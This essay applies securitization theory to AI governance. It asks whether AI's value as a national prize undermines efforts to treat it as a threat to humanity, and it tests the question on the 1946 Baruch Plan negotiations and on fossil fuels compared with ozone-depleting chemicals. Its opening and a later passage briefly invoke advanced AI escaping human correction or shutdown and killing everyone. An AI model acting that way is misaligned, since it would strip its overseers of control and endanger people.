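# AI as a threat to humanity and a source of national power: how a strategic prize affects security framing

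## The argument and the ideas behind it

Some policymakers and advisers call advanced artificial intelligence (AI) a danger to everyone alive, because humans might lose the ability to correct or stop a system more capable than themselves. Others call it a source of wealth and military strength that their country has to secure before a rival does. States facing a common danger would agree to build less AI, or to build it more slowly, whereas states in a contest each build faster.

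One line of argument holds that talk of AI as a source of national power undercuts talk of it as a threat to humanity, because the technology is useful. A state that gives up a dangerous technology also gives up the wealth and strength it brings, and a rival may gain them instead. The argument applies beyond AI, so older hazards can serve as a test. If it is right, governments should have found it hard to give up the atomic bomb and fossil fuels, which brought power to those who held them, and easier to cooperate against asteroids and natural pandemics, which offer little or nothing to anybody.

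No single author has set out the whole argument. Its parts come from scholars of international relations, a historian, an economist and two AI researchers, and some of the links between them are weak.

### How an issue becomes a matter of security

In international relations theory, securitization occurs when someone presents an issue as a threat to survival and an audience therefore accepts extraordinary measures against it. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its standard form in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Their approach is known as the Copenhagen School.

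The COVID-19 lockdowns are a familiar example. A head of government appears on television and tells the country that a new virus will kill a great many people unless everyone stays at home. The head of government is the speaker, or "securitizing actor", and the virus is the threat. The population is the referent object, meaning what the speaker says is in danger and must be protected. The viewers are also the audience, because the measures depend on their cooperation. The extraordinary measure is the order to stay indoors for months, which the same viewers would have found outrageous a year earlier. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, list the same five parts. They add that a successful securitization shows that the portrayal persuaded people, not that the threat is real.

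Copenhagen School writers call the speaker's announcement a speech act because saying the words is itself an action. An introductory text from E-International Relations quotes their comparison with betting, making a promise and naming a ship. Like a bet, the announcement needs someone to accept it, and the audience can refuse. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay that applies the theory to AI, points out that many diseases have spread without any government ordering people indoors.

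The essay also gives a hypothetical example. Country A builds a coal plant near its border, and the smoke kills ten citizens of country B every year. Nobody expects B to bomb the plant. If A then fires a missile that kills five people in B, B might consider bombing the launch site, even though fewer people died, because the missile came from an enemy rather than a neighbour that only wants electricity. The essay concludes that people make something a security issue by what they say and accept, though it grants that material facts, such as a hazard's usefulness, make some issues easier to securitize than others.

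### Humanity and the nation

Securitization theory at first dealt mainly with what Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, call the middle level of world politics, where states and other organised groups treat each other as friends or enemies. The Copenhagen School expected most securitization to happen there because such groups can easily cast each other as threats, and because a speaker who wants to protect something smaller or larger, such as a single person or the whole world, has trouble finding an audience. The 2009 article added the term macrosecuritization for cases in which the referent object is bigger than a state, such as a civilization, a religion or a bloc like "the West". In the cases that matter for AI, the referent object is humanity as a whole.

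Nations also keep people's loyalty better than humanity as a whole does. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, restating Buzan and Wæver, observe that states and civilizations persist better as objects of protection than broader groups do. They suggest this is because a nation faces a more clearly defined "other", which strengthens its members' sense of who they are. Humanity has no such "other", and a threat like a virus does not supply one even if it kills millions of people.

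The political scientist Nathan Sears built a theory of failure on this foundation. *Existential Security* (Sears, 2020) had earlier proposed a framework for security policy with humankind as its referent object, the thing to be protected. It addressed human-made dangers that could bring down civilization or cause extinction. Policy would rely on mutual restraint and resilience, with a time horizon spanning generations.

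 He also warned that the national-security frame could make these dangers worse.

Sears's doctoral dissertation at the University of Toronto, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), examines why states so rarely act on such dangers. Its abstract appears on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*. Sears argues that because no world government can speak or act for humanity, the decision falls to the great powers, whose leaders can frame a hazard in two ways. A humanity framing presents it as a threat to all people that calls for joint restraint or joint defence. A national framing presents it as a contest in which the threat is the rival state. When the humanity framing prevails, the great powers can agree on extraordinary action. When the national framing prevails, they put their own power first, and macrosecuritization fails because they fear "the Other" more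 than the hazard. Sears names three variables that determine which framing prevails: the stability of the distribution of power among states, the power and interests of the domestic actors who promote each view, and political leaders' beliefs about the threats.

Sears used "failure" for cases in which someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue called it an existential threat to humanity and offered a way to survive it, but states then did too little to reduce the danger. *Against Aschenbrenner* lists ten cases from the dissertation and counts four as successes or partial successes: the ozone hole, nuclear winter (the cooling that smoke from burning cities would cause), nuclear proliferation and biological weapons. The other six are international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the climate emergency, biodiversity loss and AI.

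Some of these verdicts are open to dispute. Haydn Belfield (2023), in the memorial essay *Nathan Sears*, doubted that the biological weapons treaty was a success, since the Soviet Union cheated on it and ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Belfield would also have questioned Sears about the control of anti-ballistic missiles, which looks like a good example of great-power cooperation. With only ten cases, reclassifying one or two would change the overall result considerably.

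Framing a threat as one to humanity also has risks. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, a response to Sears's 2020 article, warn that this framing may serve "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". Somebody has to decide who counts as humanity and what protecting it requires, and this will most likely be a security elite working inside the existing hierarchy of states. Talk of one vulnerable species also hides the fact that some people produce extreme risks and others bear them. Hobson and Corry also doubt that anyone can apply the language of security beyond the nation-state without bringing along its habits of emergency and "us and them". They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", with its pervasive planetary surveillance, as an example of where this may lead.

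Sears conceded part of this, calling his own work guilty of "papering-over difference" in remarks that Belfield quotes. The warning also matters when comparing cases, because a state that already leads in a technology can keep its lead by calling for restraint on everyone's behalf. A speech about humanity is therefore poor evidence of a government's aims.

### The prize argument

Sears's variables concern states, domestic groups and leaders, but not the hazard itself. Hazards differ enormously in what people can gain by holding them.

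The historian Michael Bess groups AI with fossil fuels, nuclear technology and synthetic biology. He argues that all four are exceptionally powerful, could do great good as well as great harm, and are hard to control both technically and politically. Their power makes them hard to resist, and states race to obtain them for fear of ending up at the mercy of whoever gets there first. This race makes states less cautious and less open. Bess does not think technology in general is inevitable, because people leave feasible inventions alone when the return is poor. Engineers could build supersonic airliners by the 1970s, for example, but the planes cost too much to run, and today's jets fly no faster than those of the 1960s.

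Every technology in Bess's group offers a large gain, so studying these technologies alone cannot establish that the gain obstructs restraint. Bess excludes asteroids and super-volcanoes because they strike so rarely and people may be unable to stop them. A test of the argument has to include such hazards, which offer no gain.

The researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work) to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon. In *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they note that investors do not put tens of billions of dollars into creating superviruses, and that nobody pays supervirus engineers millions a year. AI attracts that money because, in their view, it yields wealth and power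 up to an unknown threshold, beyond which it is fatal. They compare it to a nuclear industry in which plants earn more the further they enrich their uranium, until at some unknown level the atmosphere ignites.

The contrast holds for private investors but less well for governments. The Soviet weapons programme shows that a state may pay for pathogens that no investor would fund. The argument about national framing depends on strategic advantage, which is a different incentive from profit.

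Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. Leaders can frame a hazard as humanity's problem or as part of a contest with a rival, and the framings compete for priority. This is Sears's step.
2. The nation starts with an advantage in that competition, because it has a ready audience and a clear "other". Buzan and Wæver supply this.
3. Some hazards are also sources of power, and states compete for them for that reason. Here the argument relies on Bess, with Yudkowsky and Soares adding the flow of money.
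4. Restraint therefore costs a state something it wants, and costs it more if a rival does not hold back too. The economist Scott Barrett's work on public goods, described below, explains why such restraint is hard to sustain.
5. The larger the advantage that leaders expect, the more the rival weighs in their decisions and the less the hazard does. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells come closest to this when they write that perceived risk and hostility towards adversaries both interact with the advantage that states expect from transformative AI.
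6. The national framing prevails, and macrosecuritization fails. This is Sears's conclusion.

The argument depends most on its fifth step, which has the least support. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied the language of 25 American texts. Their study can show how people frame AI, but not that a bigger expected advantage changes the framing.

Cause and effect might also run the other way, with the national framing creating the prize or at least inflating it. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that once people regard AI supremacy as essential to a state's survival, a race is on even if no real competitor exists. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a similar effect in domestic politics, where policymakers who conflate AI leadership with national security create an almost irresistible argument against meaningful regulation. Both directions can be true at once, in which case a modest expected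 gain could grow through repetition. Asteroids and pandemics are useful comparisons because they offer very little strategic gain for a speaker to exaggerate.

Other writers explain the failures without treating rivalry as the main cause. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of the United States, the European Union and China, attributes poor coordination on AI to the lack of a shared object, because the three governments' institutions define AI as different things to govern. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov find that policymakers in a system of sovereign states tend to "eternalize" threats such as nuclear weapons and climate change. If either account fully explains the failures, they should be about as common for hazards that offer no strategic prize as for hazards that do.

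### What counts as a prize

A prize is the advantage over rivals that a state expects from possessing or using the hazardous thing itself. Under a looser definition, almost any benefit would count. An atomic bomb offers a prize because the weapon that endangers everyone also makes its owner stronger. The benefits of a vaccine don't meet this definition. The country that develops one first may earn money and influence, but those gains come from the defence, and the virus itself gives its host country nothing. The distinction matters because a race for bombs produces more of the hazard, while a race for vaccines produces more protection against it.

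The definition of a strategic prize depends on expected benefits, so a prize can affect policy even if it later proves worthless. Those benefits can include prestige as well as weapons and income, provided the prestige comes from having the hazardous thing. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, cites work that identifies prestige as the driver of the US-Soviet Space Race.

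Some prizes are separable, meaning that a state can have the advantage without the hazard, for instance by using a safe substitute. A factory owner who wants cold storage does not care which gas runs the refrigerator. Where a good substitute exists, a state gives up little by avoiding the hazard, so a large prize need not prevent restraint.

The definition also narrows the criticism of national framing. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe a government that fears AI-assisted biological weapons and, purely for its own safety, makes developers limit what their models can do in biology, which makes other countries safer too. The two conclude that the effect of securitization depends less on the referent object than on how people frame the threat and which measures they take. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, makes the compatible point about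 nuclear weapons that neglecting humanity's survival also defeats the central purpose of national security, which is survival. National and common interests can therefore coincide when protecting the nation requires keeping a hazard out, and a national framing does harm mainly when protection seems to require possessing the hazard.

Timing also affects the size of a prize. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), a journal article that extends Sears's work, examines why nuclear weapons arrived and stayed. In a summary for a general audience, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, its author points to early disagreement about whether the bomb was an existential threat. By the time more people recognised the danger, institutions had formed around the weapons and made them hard to remove. The author adds that living citizens and leaders receive most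 of the perceived benefit of deterrence, while other countries and future generations bear most of the expected harm. A prize that arrives during a leader's term can therefore outweigh a much larger loss that probably arrives after it.

A public good benefits everyone, including those who did nothing to provide it. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett sorts global public goods by what it takes to supply them. One or a few capable states can supply some of them alone, and the standard example is deflecting an asteroid. Others require every state to refrain from something, such as testing nuclear weapons, so a single defector can spoil them.

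Asteroids offer hardly any strategic prize, and deflecting one does not require universal agreement, so either factor could explain any success in asteroid defence. Natural pandemics help distinguish between these explanations because a virus also offers no prize, but containing it depends on many governments, including weak ones.

### Four questions for each hazard

Four questions make the cases comparable.

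- How large was the perceived prize? The answer has to come from what leaders said, wrote and paid for before the outcome. Otherwise the argument turns circular, and a prize counts as large simply because states refused to give it up.
- Was the prize separable? If a safe substitute gave states most of what they wanted, success at restraint does not show that they were willing to sacrifice power.
- Who would have lost by restraint? A country may lose little overall while an army, an industry or a ministry loses a great deal, and Sears's theory gives such domestic actors a large part in deciding which framing prevails. Losses also fall unevenly between states, since a ban costs most to whoever is ahead or expects to be.
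- What happened? Speeches, treaties and changes in the hazard itself are separate results. Belfield's objection about the Soviet programme applies here: governments can agree that a weapon threatens humanity, sign a treaty against it, and go on building it in secret.

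## The atomic bomb and the failed plan for international control

The atomic bomb is the clearest example of a hazard that is also a strategic prize. In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up once an international system of control was working. The Soviet Union responded with its own plan five days later. Both governments said they wanted to abolish the weapon, but by the end of the year they had not agreed on how to do it.

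### The scientists' warnings

Some physicists foresaw the bomb and tried to limit it before anyone could build one. Leo Szilard pressed colleagues to keep their fission research secret, but a study cited in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* rates his success as limited or ambiguous at best. Niels Bohr appealed to Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to plan for international control before the war ended. Hillsdale College recounts that the two leaders instead agreed on a memorandum rejecting any international agreement on the control and use of "Tube Alloys", the British code name for the project.

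In June 1945 a committee of scientists at the University of Chicago, chaired by James Franck and including Szilard, warned the War Department that the American lead would last only a few years. They argued that the country would lose the trust it needed for an agreement to prevent an arms race if it attacked Japan by surprise. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place instead. The government still bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

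By November the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada had come to accept much of this reasoning. Their Agreed Declaration stated that the bomb was a means of destruction "hitherto unknown", that there was no adequate defence against it, and that no single nation could keep a monopoly on it. If no monopoly could last, the United States would lose its lead anyway, and would give up little by trading it early for safety. But many Americans did not believe the monopoly would end, because they thought no other country had the industry to repeat what theirs had done.

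The United Nations General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission on 24 January 1946 to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons and keeping atomic energy for peaceful use.

### Dangerous and safe activities

The American proposal began with five consultants to a committee led by Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company, chaired the group. The other members were J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, and three business executives. Historians therefore call their report the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

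Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, first considered and unanimously rejected the obvious scheme, in which countries promise not to make bombs and inspectors check that they keep the promise. A country that wants electricity and a country that wants bombs mine the same ore and run much the same plants until late in the process, so an inspector would have to judge what the owner intended. One uranium enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors to check on people as well as meters. The report's board doubted that able people would want the job, which it thought offered inspectors "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Worse, the constant suspicion would give governments a reason to cheat.

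Their solution was to change what counted as a violation. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant. Any government that then opened a uranium mine would break the rules, and nobody would have to prove what the ore was for.

The board called an activity dangerous if it solved, or with small changes could solve, one of three problems in making a weapon:

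- obtaining the raw materials;
- producing plutonium or uranium-235 of sufficient quality and in sufficient quantity;
- turning those materials into a bomb.

That definition covered uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could keep the rest under licence, including radioactive tracers for medicine and small research reactors. The board also wanted to let them run some large power reactors on "denatured" fuel, which is mixed with a substance that makes it useless for a bomb until the substance is removed. A government that seized the fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons, which would give other countries that long to respond.

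The distinction between safe and dangerous had weaknesses, some of which the board admitted. Only dangerous reactors could make the fuel for safe ones, so the Authority would have to generate about one kilowatt in a dangerous reactor for every kilowatt from a safe one. About half of all atomic power would therefore remain an international monopoly. Denaturing also raised public doubts. According to the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press release issued less than two weeks after the board's report was published, these questions led General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, to convene its leading scientists to assess how much safety the method gave.

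Under the plan, countries could have the electricity, isotopes and research that were part of the prize without owning anything that makes a bomb. But military strength was also part of the prize, and no safe substitute would let a government threaten a rival's cities, so the plan could only work if governments gave up that ability.

### Who would give way first

In early 1946 the United States had the bombs, the plants that made their explosive material, the laboratory that designed them and most of the practical knowledge. The plan would eventually require it to give up all of this. The board wanted the Authority to begin with the world's uranium and take over production plants and weapons research later. From the start, it required that if the plan collapsed, a nation "such as the United States" should still be secure compared with any other. It noted that the plants would remain on American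 soil throughout the transition.

Acheson's committee stated more bluntly, in the letter accompanying the report, that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when it proposed the scheme, or even when the Authority began operating. The committee also estimated that the information the United States would have to disclose for the first talks might save up to a year for a country that could otherwise build a bomb in five. Soviet delegates were still quoting the letter against Washington years later. According to the United Nations record of one General Assembly debate, another delegate protested that they were taking it out of context.

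The board conceded that the order of the steps "may be decisive for the acceptability of the international controls" but left the question to the negotiators.

Truman gave the negotiation to Bernard Baruch, a financier, who addressed the UN commission on 14 June 1946. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority and its ownership of dangerous activities but added swift penalties for countries that broke the rules. None of the five permanent members of the Security Council could use its veto to protect an offender. Baruch argued that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, which would leave no time for long debates. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was operating and the penalties were in place.

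Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, reversed the order by proposing to begin with a ban, in *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). Governments would destroy their existing bombs within three months and pass laws against violations within six, according to a press report of the time (National Library of New Zealand, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*). According to a history by OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information, measures to enforce the ban would come afterwards, and Gromyko refused any change to the veto.

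Each government proposed a timetable in which the other took the first large risk. If Baruch's plan had taken effect and broken down after two years, the Soviet Union would already have let foreign geologists survey its uranium and put its own bomb project at risk, while the United States would still have had its bombs. If Gromyko's plan had broken down at the same point, the United States would have destroyed its bombs, though its scientists would still have known how to build new ones, and the Soviet Union would have revealed nothing.

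A simultaneous exchange was hard to design because the two sides had very different things to give up. The Americans had finished weapons that they could count and dismantle in public, while the Soviets could offer access to a secret project and a closed country.

Positions moved a little in the autumn. A summary in the Wilson Center Digital Archive describes a cable of 7 November in which the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed to Stalin that they add an institution for international control, created through the Security Council, where the veto applied. Baruch's text of 5 December, which survives in Russian in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* (Gromyko, 1946), provided for a transition in stages and let the commission decide when each stage was complete and when the last one began. By then both governments accepted some kind of control but still disagreed about who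 would run it.

On 30 December the twelve-member commission adopted the American position by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Such a lopsided majority cannot have reassured Moscow about who would decide when the final stage began. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union was expected to argue that the veto clause violated the UN Charter, according to a press account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

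### What leaders thought the bomb was worth

The American papers show how highly the bomb was valued. Barnard and colleagues wrote that atomic energy mattered so much to a country's military power, and possibly its economy, that other countries had an "overwhelming" incentive to develop it. They expected rivalry over uranium to be far stronger than the existing rivalry over oil. Baruch told the commission that a country needed "more than words" before it would give up "any winning weapons". That July, Truman wrote to Baruch that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure the rest of the world could not arm against it.

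Not all of Truman's advisers agreed. In September 1945, Henry Stimson, the outgoing Secretary of War, had urged a direct approach to the Soviet Union and warned that negotiating while showing off the bomb would only deepen Soviet suspicion. Truman's own views are also disputed. In *The Most Awful Responsibility*, the historian Wellerstein (2025) describes a president struggling for control of the weapon. According to a summary by the Harvard STS Program, Wellerstein regards Truman as possibly the most anti-nuclear American president of the century, but constrained by domestic and international politics. If so, the prize had its effect less through Truman's ambitions than through those of the people around him, which fits Sears's emphasis on domestic groups.

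Public opinion limited Truman's options. In polls in the autumn of 1945, most Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb. Yet Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported in June 1946 that the mainstream press had welcomed Baruch's speech almost without exception. Even the New York *Daily News*, which would have preferred an open arms race, thought Baruch's plan the best one if there had to be a plan. The two attitudes are easier to reconcile given the plan's timetable, which would have let the United States keep its bombs for years.

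The best evidence on the Soviet side is a conversation between Stalin and Igor Kurchatov, the scientist in charge of the Soviet bomb project, on the evening of 25 January 1946, the day after the General Assembly created its commission. According to Kurchatov's notes (1946), Stalin promised all the help the project needed and wanted the work done on "a Russian scale", without regard to saving money. The war had devastated the country only months before. Stalin made this commitment well before the failure in New York, so it is a fair measure of how much he valued the prize then.

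The notes are less informative about Stalin's motive, because his order to Kurchatov would make sense whether he wanted an advantage over the United States or only wanted to end the American one. A government that only wanted to end a rival's advantage might accept a ban it could verify, but one that wanted its own advantage would not.

### Would distrust have been enough?

Perhaps the plan would have failed even if the bomb had offered no advantage to anybody, since the American and Soviet governments were on such poor terms that they might have quarrelled over any kind of inspection. The Authority's geologists would have needed a continuing right to return to any region of the Soviet Union, and Barnard and colleagues expected even Americans to find such visitors obnoxious. In a historical study summarised in the review of nuclear analogies, Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the collapse of support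 to the growing Cold War, fears for sovereignty, too much secrecy, and domestic political manoeuvring.

This explanation is partly right, but it leaves out why inspection had to be so intrusive. A plant would need 300 inspectors only if its country wanted the bomb. The board itself called national rivalry in the development of atomic energy "the heart of the difficulty", and designed the Authority to remove that rivalry because it thought no police system could cope with it. The dates also count against distrust of inspection as the main cause. Stalin gave Kurchatov his promise almost five months before Baruch described any inspection or asked anyone to give up a veto. Objections to those terms therefore cannot explain the Soviet decision to build the bomb, though they may have hardened the refusal to stop.

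Distrust also raised the value of the bomb. The less a country trusts a rival, the more it fears that rival's monopoly, and the board observed that suspicion of another country's good faith was a strong incentive to start a secret programme. The two explanations are therefore hard to separate using this case alone.

The review reports a comparison by Boudreaux and colleagues between the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968. They credit the treaty's relative success to mutual vulnerability, because once each superpower could destroy the other, both had an interest in keeping other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The superpowers still distrusted each other deeply in 1968, so distrust alone does not explain why the treaty fared better. The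 treaty also demanded less of them. It let both keep their weapons and restrained countries that had none, whereas the 1946 plan had asked the United States to surrender its monopoly and the Soviet Union to stop trying to break it. Inspection technology and diplomacy had also improved by 1968, so the comparison does not prove that the change in terms made the difference.

### How the weapons became permanent

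The failure of 1946 does not explain why the bomb still exists eighty years later. Matthew Rendall, a political scientist at the University of Nottingham, addresses that question in his 2026 *European Journal of International Relations* article, *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*.

The early disagreement about the bomb's danger, on which Rendall's argument rests, extended to national leaders. Leading scientists and quite a few politicians wanted international control or even world government, but Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. Rendall treats what followed as a case of the "Collingridge dilemma", the problem that a technology is easiest to control while its effects are still unclear.

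The Acheson-Lilienthal report supports this account in one respect. It came from people as alarmed as anyone in government, but the danger it described was the destruction of cities in a surprise attack. It told the public that nobody could expect to reproduce the sun's fusion reactions on earth in the foreseeable future. The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in 1952. Hydrogen weapons made it reasonable to talk about the end of civilization, but they arrived after the best chance to prevent them had passed.

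The second part of the argument is about deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. Rendall accepts that nuclear weapons may make major wars rarer, as many people believe, but points out that the destruction will be far greater when deterrence eventually fails. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, had earlier called deterrence a "front-loaded good" because it leaves so much of the expected harm to later generations.

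The risk of nuclear war can seem acceptable to each leader in turn even as it accumulates over generations. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of nuclear war is one in 200 each year. A leader who serves for four years faces a risk of about 2 per cent, which may look tolerable compared with the risk of a conventional war without the bomb. Over a century the chance rises to about 39 per cent, and over five centuries to about 92 per cent. Yet each new leader faces the same four-year calculation and has the same reason to keep the weapons.

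Voters seem less calculating. In surveys that Rendall cites, Americans and Russians thought nuclear war surprisingly likely, but few named it among their country's main problems. In research from the 1980s, respondents saw it as a problem for the distant future, unlike unemployment or inflation, and felt they could do nothing about it.

The benefit in Rendall's account is deterrence, whereas the prize of 1946 was a monopoly, which gives one country an edge only until others catch up. Deterrence can make two rivals both feel safer at once, and neither needs to be ahead. It still involves an advantage over rivals, but a defensive one, because a country that disarmed alone would be at the mercy of one that had not. So the weapons stayed valuable after the American lead was gone, and by then armed services, laboratories and alliances depended on them too.

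Lewis-Jones offers a different reason why states keep their nuclear weapons. Because deterrence puts a state's own existence at risk, Lewis-Jones concludes that survival cannot be the nuclear powers' real aim. Instead, they are protecting their "ontological security", or stable sense of who they are. A nuclear power has come to see itself as a nuclear power, and it confirms this identity through routine, as when NATO declares that it will remain a nuclear alliance as long as nuclear weapons exist. Hostility can become part of the routine. Lewis-Jones draws on Jennifer Mitzen's argument that a state can grow attached to a conflict because it defines itself through that conflict, even while the conflict endangers its population. Disarmament would then feel to the state like a loss of identity.

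The inference about survival is hasty. A government may accept a small yearly risk of destruction because it believes the alternative is a larger risk of invasion or defeat, and Rendall's account explains the same behaviour this way without appealing to identity. Identity also cannot explain the failure of 1946, when the United States had owned the bomb for less than a year and the Soviet Union did not have one. It is a more plausible explanation of what happened later. Over decades of possession, a government could come to value the weapon as part of itself and not just for its use, and this attachment might outlast the strategic reasons. Lewis-Jones sees some hope in identity, because liberal states also see themselves as law-abiding and humane, which fits badly with threatening to kill millions of civilians. If leaders felt the contradiction strongly enough, disarmament could restore their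 self-image instead of damaging it.

### What carries over to AI

Writers on AI governance often return to this history. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz identifies 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear record, and argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that a proposal that locks in one country's lead will not look fair to its rivals. Toby Ord argues that because Soviet spies obtained secrets even from Los Alamos, a leading AI developer should not count on a long lead in which to work on safety. Zaidi and Dafoe find some encouragement in the years 1944 to 1951, when the shock of the bomb led people to take seriously ideas that would normally have sounded naive, but they caution that all of this rests on a single case.

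The main limit of the comparison is that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Most of the scholars in the review therefore decline to call the competition over AI an arms race, though they accept that there may be one in its military applications.

In the Acheson-Lilienthal report, Barnard and colleagues could separate dangerous activities from safe ones because every route to a bomb began with uranium. They wrote that protection would be "vastly more difficult" if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) similarly contrasts AI with nuclear energy, which involves a well-defined set of techniques and specific materials that are unevenly spread around the world. Several works in Hatz's review propose that advanced computer chips could play uranium's role for AI,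 since few companies can make them. Sastry and colleagues, who developed the idea, acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation. They also acknowledge that uranium offers no parallel to the release of a trained model, which others can then run without repeating the training.

AI is also a broader prize than the bomb was. Under the American plan, a country that renounced the bomb in 1946 would have given up a single weapon and kept the electricity and medical isotopes. Holding back AI in general would mean losing gains in medicine, industry and administration as well as in war, unless somebody can separate dangerous activities from safe ones, as the board did for atomic energy.

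## Fossil fuels, compared with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer

Burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide, which traps heat in the atmosphere. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, drift into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In both cases scientists warned that everyday products were damaging the atmosphere that all countries share. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut CFCs and have since nearly eliminated them. They signed a climate treaty in 1992, but the world still burns fossil fuels at close to the highest rate in history.

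Sears counted the ozone hole among the successes and global warming among the failures. The prize argument offers an easy explanation for the difference, since fossil fuels helped make states powerful and CFCs were used mainly for cooling. But fossil fuels are also far more expensive to replace, and their owners have far more to lose. Either fact might explain the difference without rivalry between states.

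### How oil became a source of naval power

Coal powered the factories, railways and steamships that made Britain the leading industrial country of the nineteenth century. Oil later powered cars, tanks and aircraft. Countries without their own supply had to buy it, which gave the sellers leverage. In 1973, for example, Arab producers cut off oil to the United States because it was arming Israel during a war.

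The Royal Navy's change from coal to oil shows the military part of this prize. When Winston Churchill took charge of the navy in 1911, its battleships ran mainly on coal, which Britain had in abundance. According to *Naval Innovation* (Dahl, 2001), taking on coal exhausted the whole crew, and ships could hardly ever do it at sea, so a quarter of the fleet might be in harbour refuelling at any one time. Oil flowed through pipes and needed far fewer stokers.

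Churchill set out oil's advantages to the House of Commons in July 1913 (Hansard, 1913). Oil made warships faster and took them at least 40 per cent further than the same weight of coal. Any navy could have these benefits, but Churchill thought that being able to refuel at sea particularly favoured Britain, which had the stronger fleet. In a war, the weaker fleet could wait in port for its moment, while the stronger had to stay at sea to keep it there. Oil was a prize in the strict sense, because the advantage over a rival came from burning the fuel itself.

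Churchill wanted a division of battleships fast enough to outmanoeuvre the German fleet, and the naval war college calculated that they would need to reach 25 knots, at least four more than existing ships could manage. Only oil could provide that much power, but relying on it was risky because Britain had almost none of its own. Churchill told Parliament that the Admiralty should own or control at least part of its supply at the source, and in 1914 the government bought 51 per cent of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, which later became BP. Churchill afterwards wrote that "mastery itself was the prize of the venture."

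Oil gave the British navy a smaller advantage than expected. Dahl points out that Admiral John Fisher, Churchill's adviser, was misinformed when he insisted that Germany was ahead in oil engines, and that Germany built no large surface warships that ran on oil alone until after the First World War. British ships did gain some speed, but in 1917 submarine attacks on tankers left the navy so short of fuel that it kept ships in harbour and limited its destroyers to 20 knots. By the Second World War every navy used oil and the advantage had gone, but none could return to coal without falling behind the others.

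Historians disagree about how far commercial interests drove the navy's change to oil. Dahl concludes from Fisher's and Churchill's letters that their reasons were military. Henry (2021), in *Petroleum Politics and Persuasion*, stresses the role of Charles Greenway of Anglo-Persian, who needed money and presented the company's interests as the navy's. Churchill then took up Greenway's case in Parliament. The two accounts are mostly about different decisions. Churchill had ordered the oil-burning battleships two years before the government bought shares in Anglo-Persian, so the change to oil may have been strategic even if lobbying helps explain why the government chose that company.

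### Climate change in the Security Council

Nearly a century later, Britain tried to persuade the United Nations Security Council that the effects of burning these fuels were a matter of security. Margaret Beckett, the British Foreign Secretary, chaired the Council's first debate on climate change on 17 April 2007. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Holds First-Ever Debate on Impact of Climate Change* (2007), Beckett warned of migration, famine and competition for water, and said the issue concerned "our collective security" and not narrow national security. This is almost exactly what Sears meant by a humanity framing. Papua New Guinea's delegate, speaking for the Pacific islands, compared the danger climate change poses to small islands with the danger guns and bombs pose to large nations.

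The objections were mostly about who had the right to decide. China's delegate said that the Security Council lacked the expertise and was the wrong place for a decision that many countries should take part in. Pakistan's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries, complained that the Council was encroaching on the work of the General Assembly and the Economic and Social Council, at the expense of the UN's wider membership.

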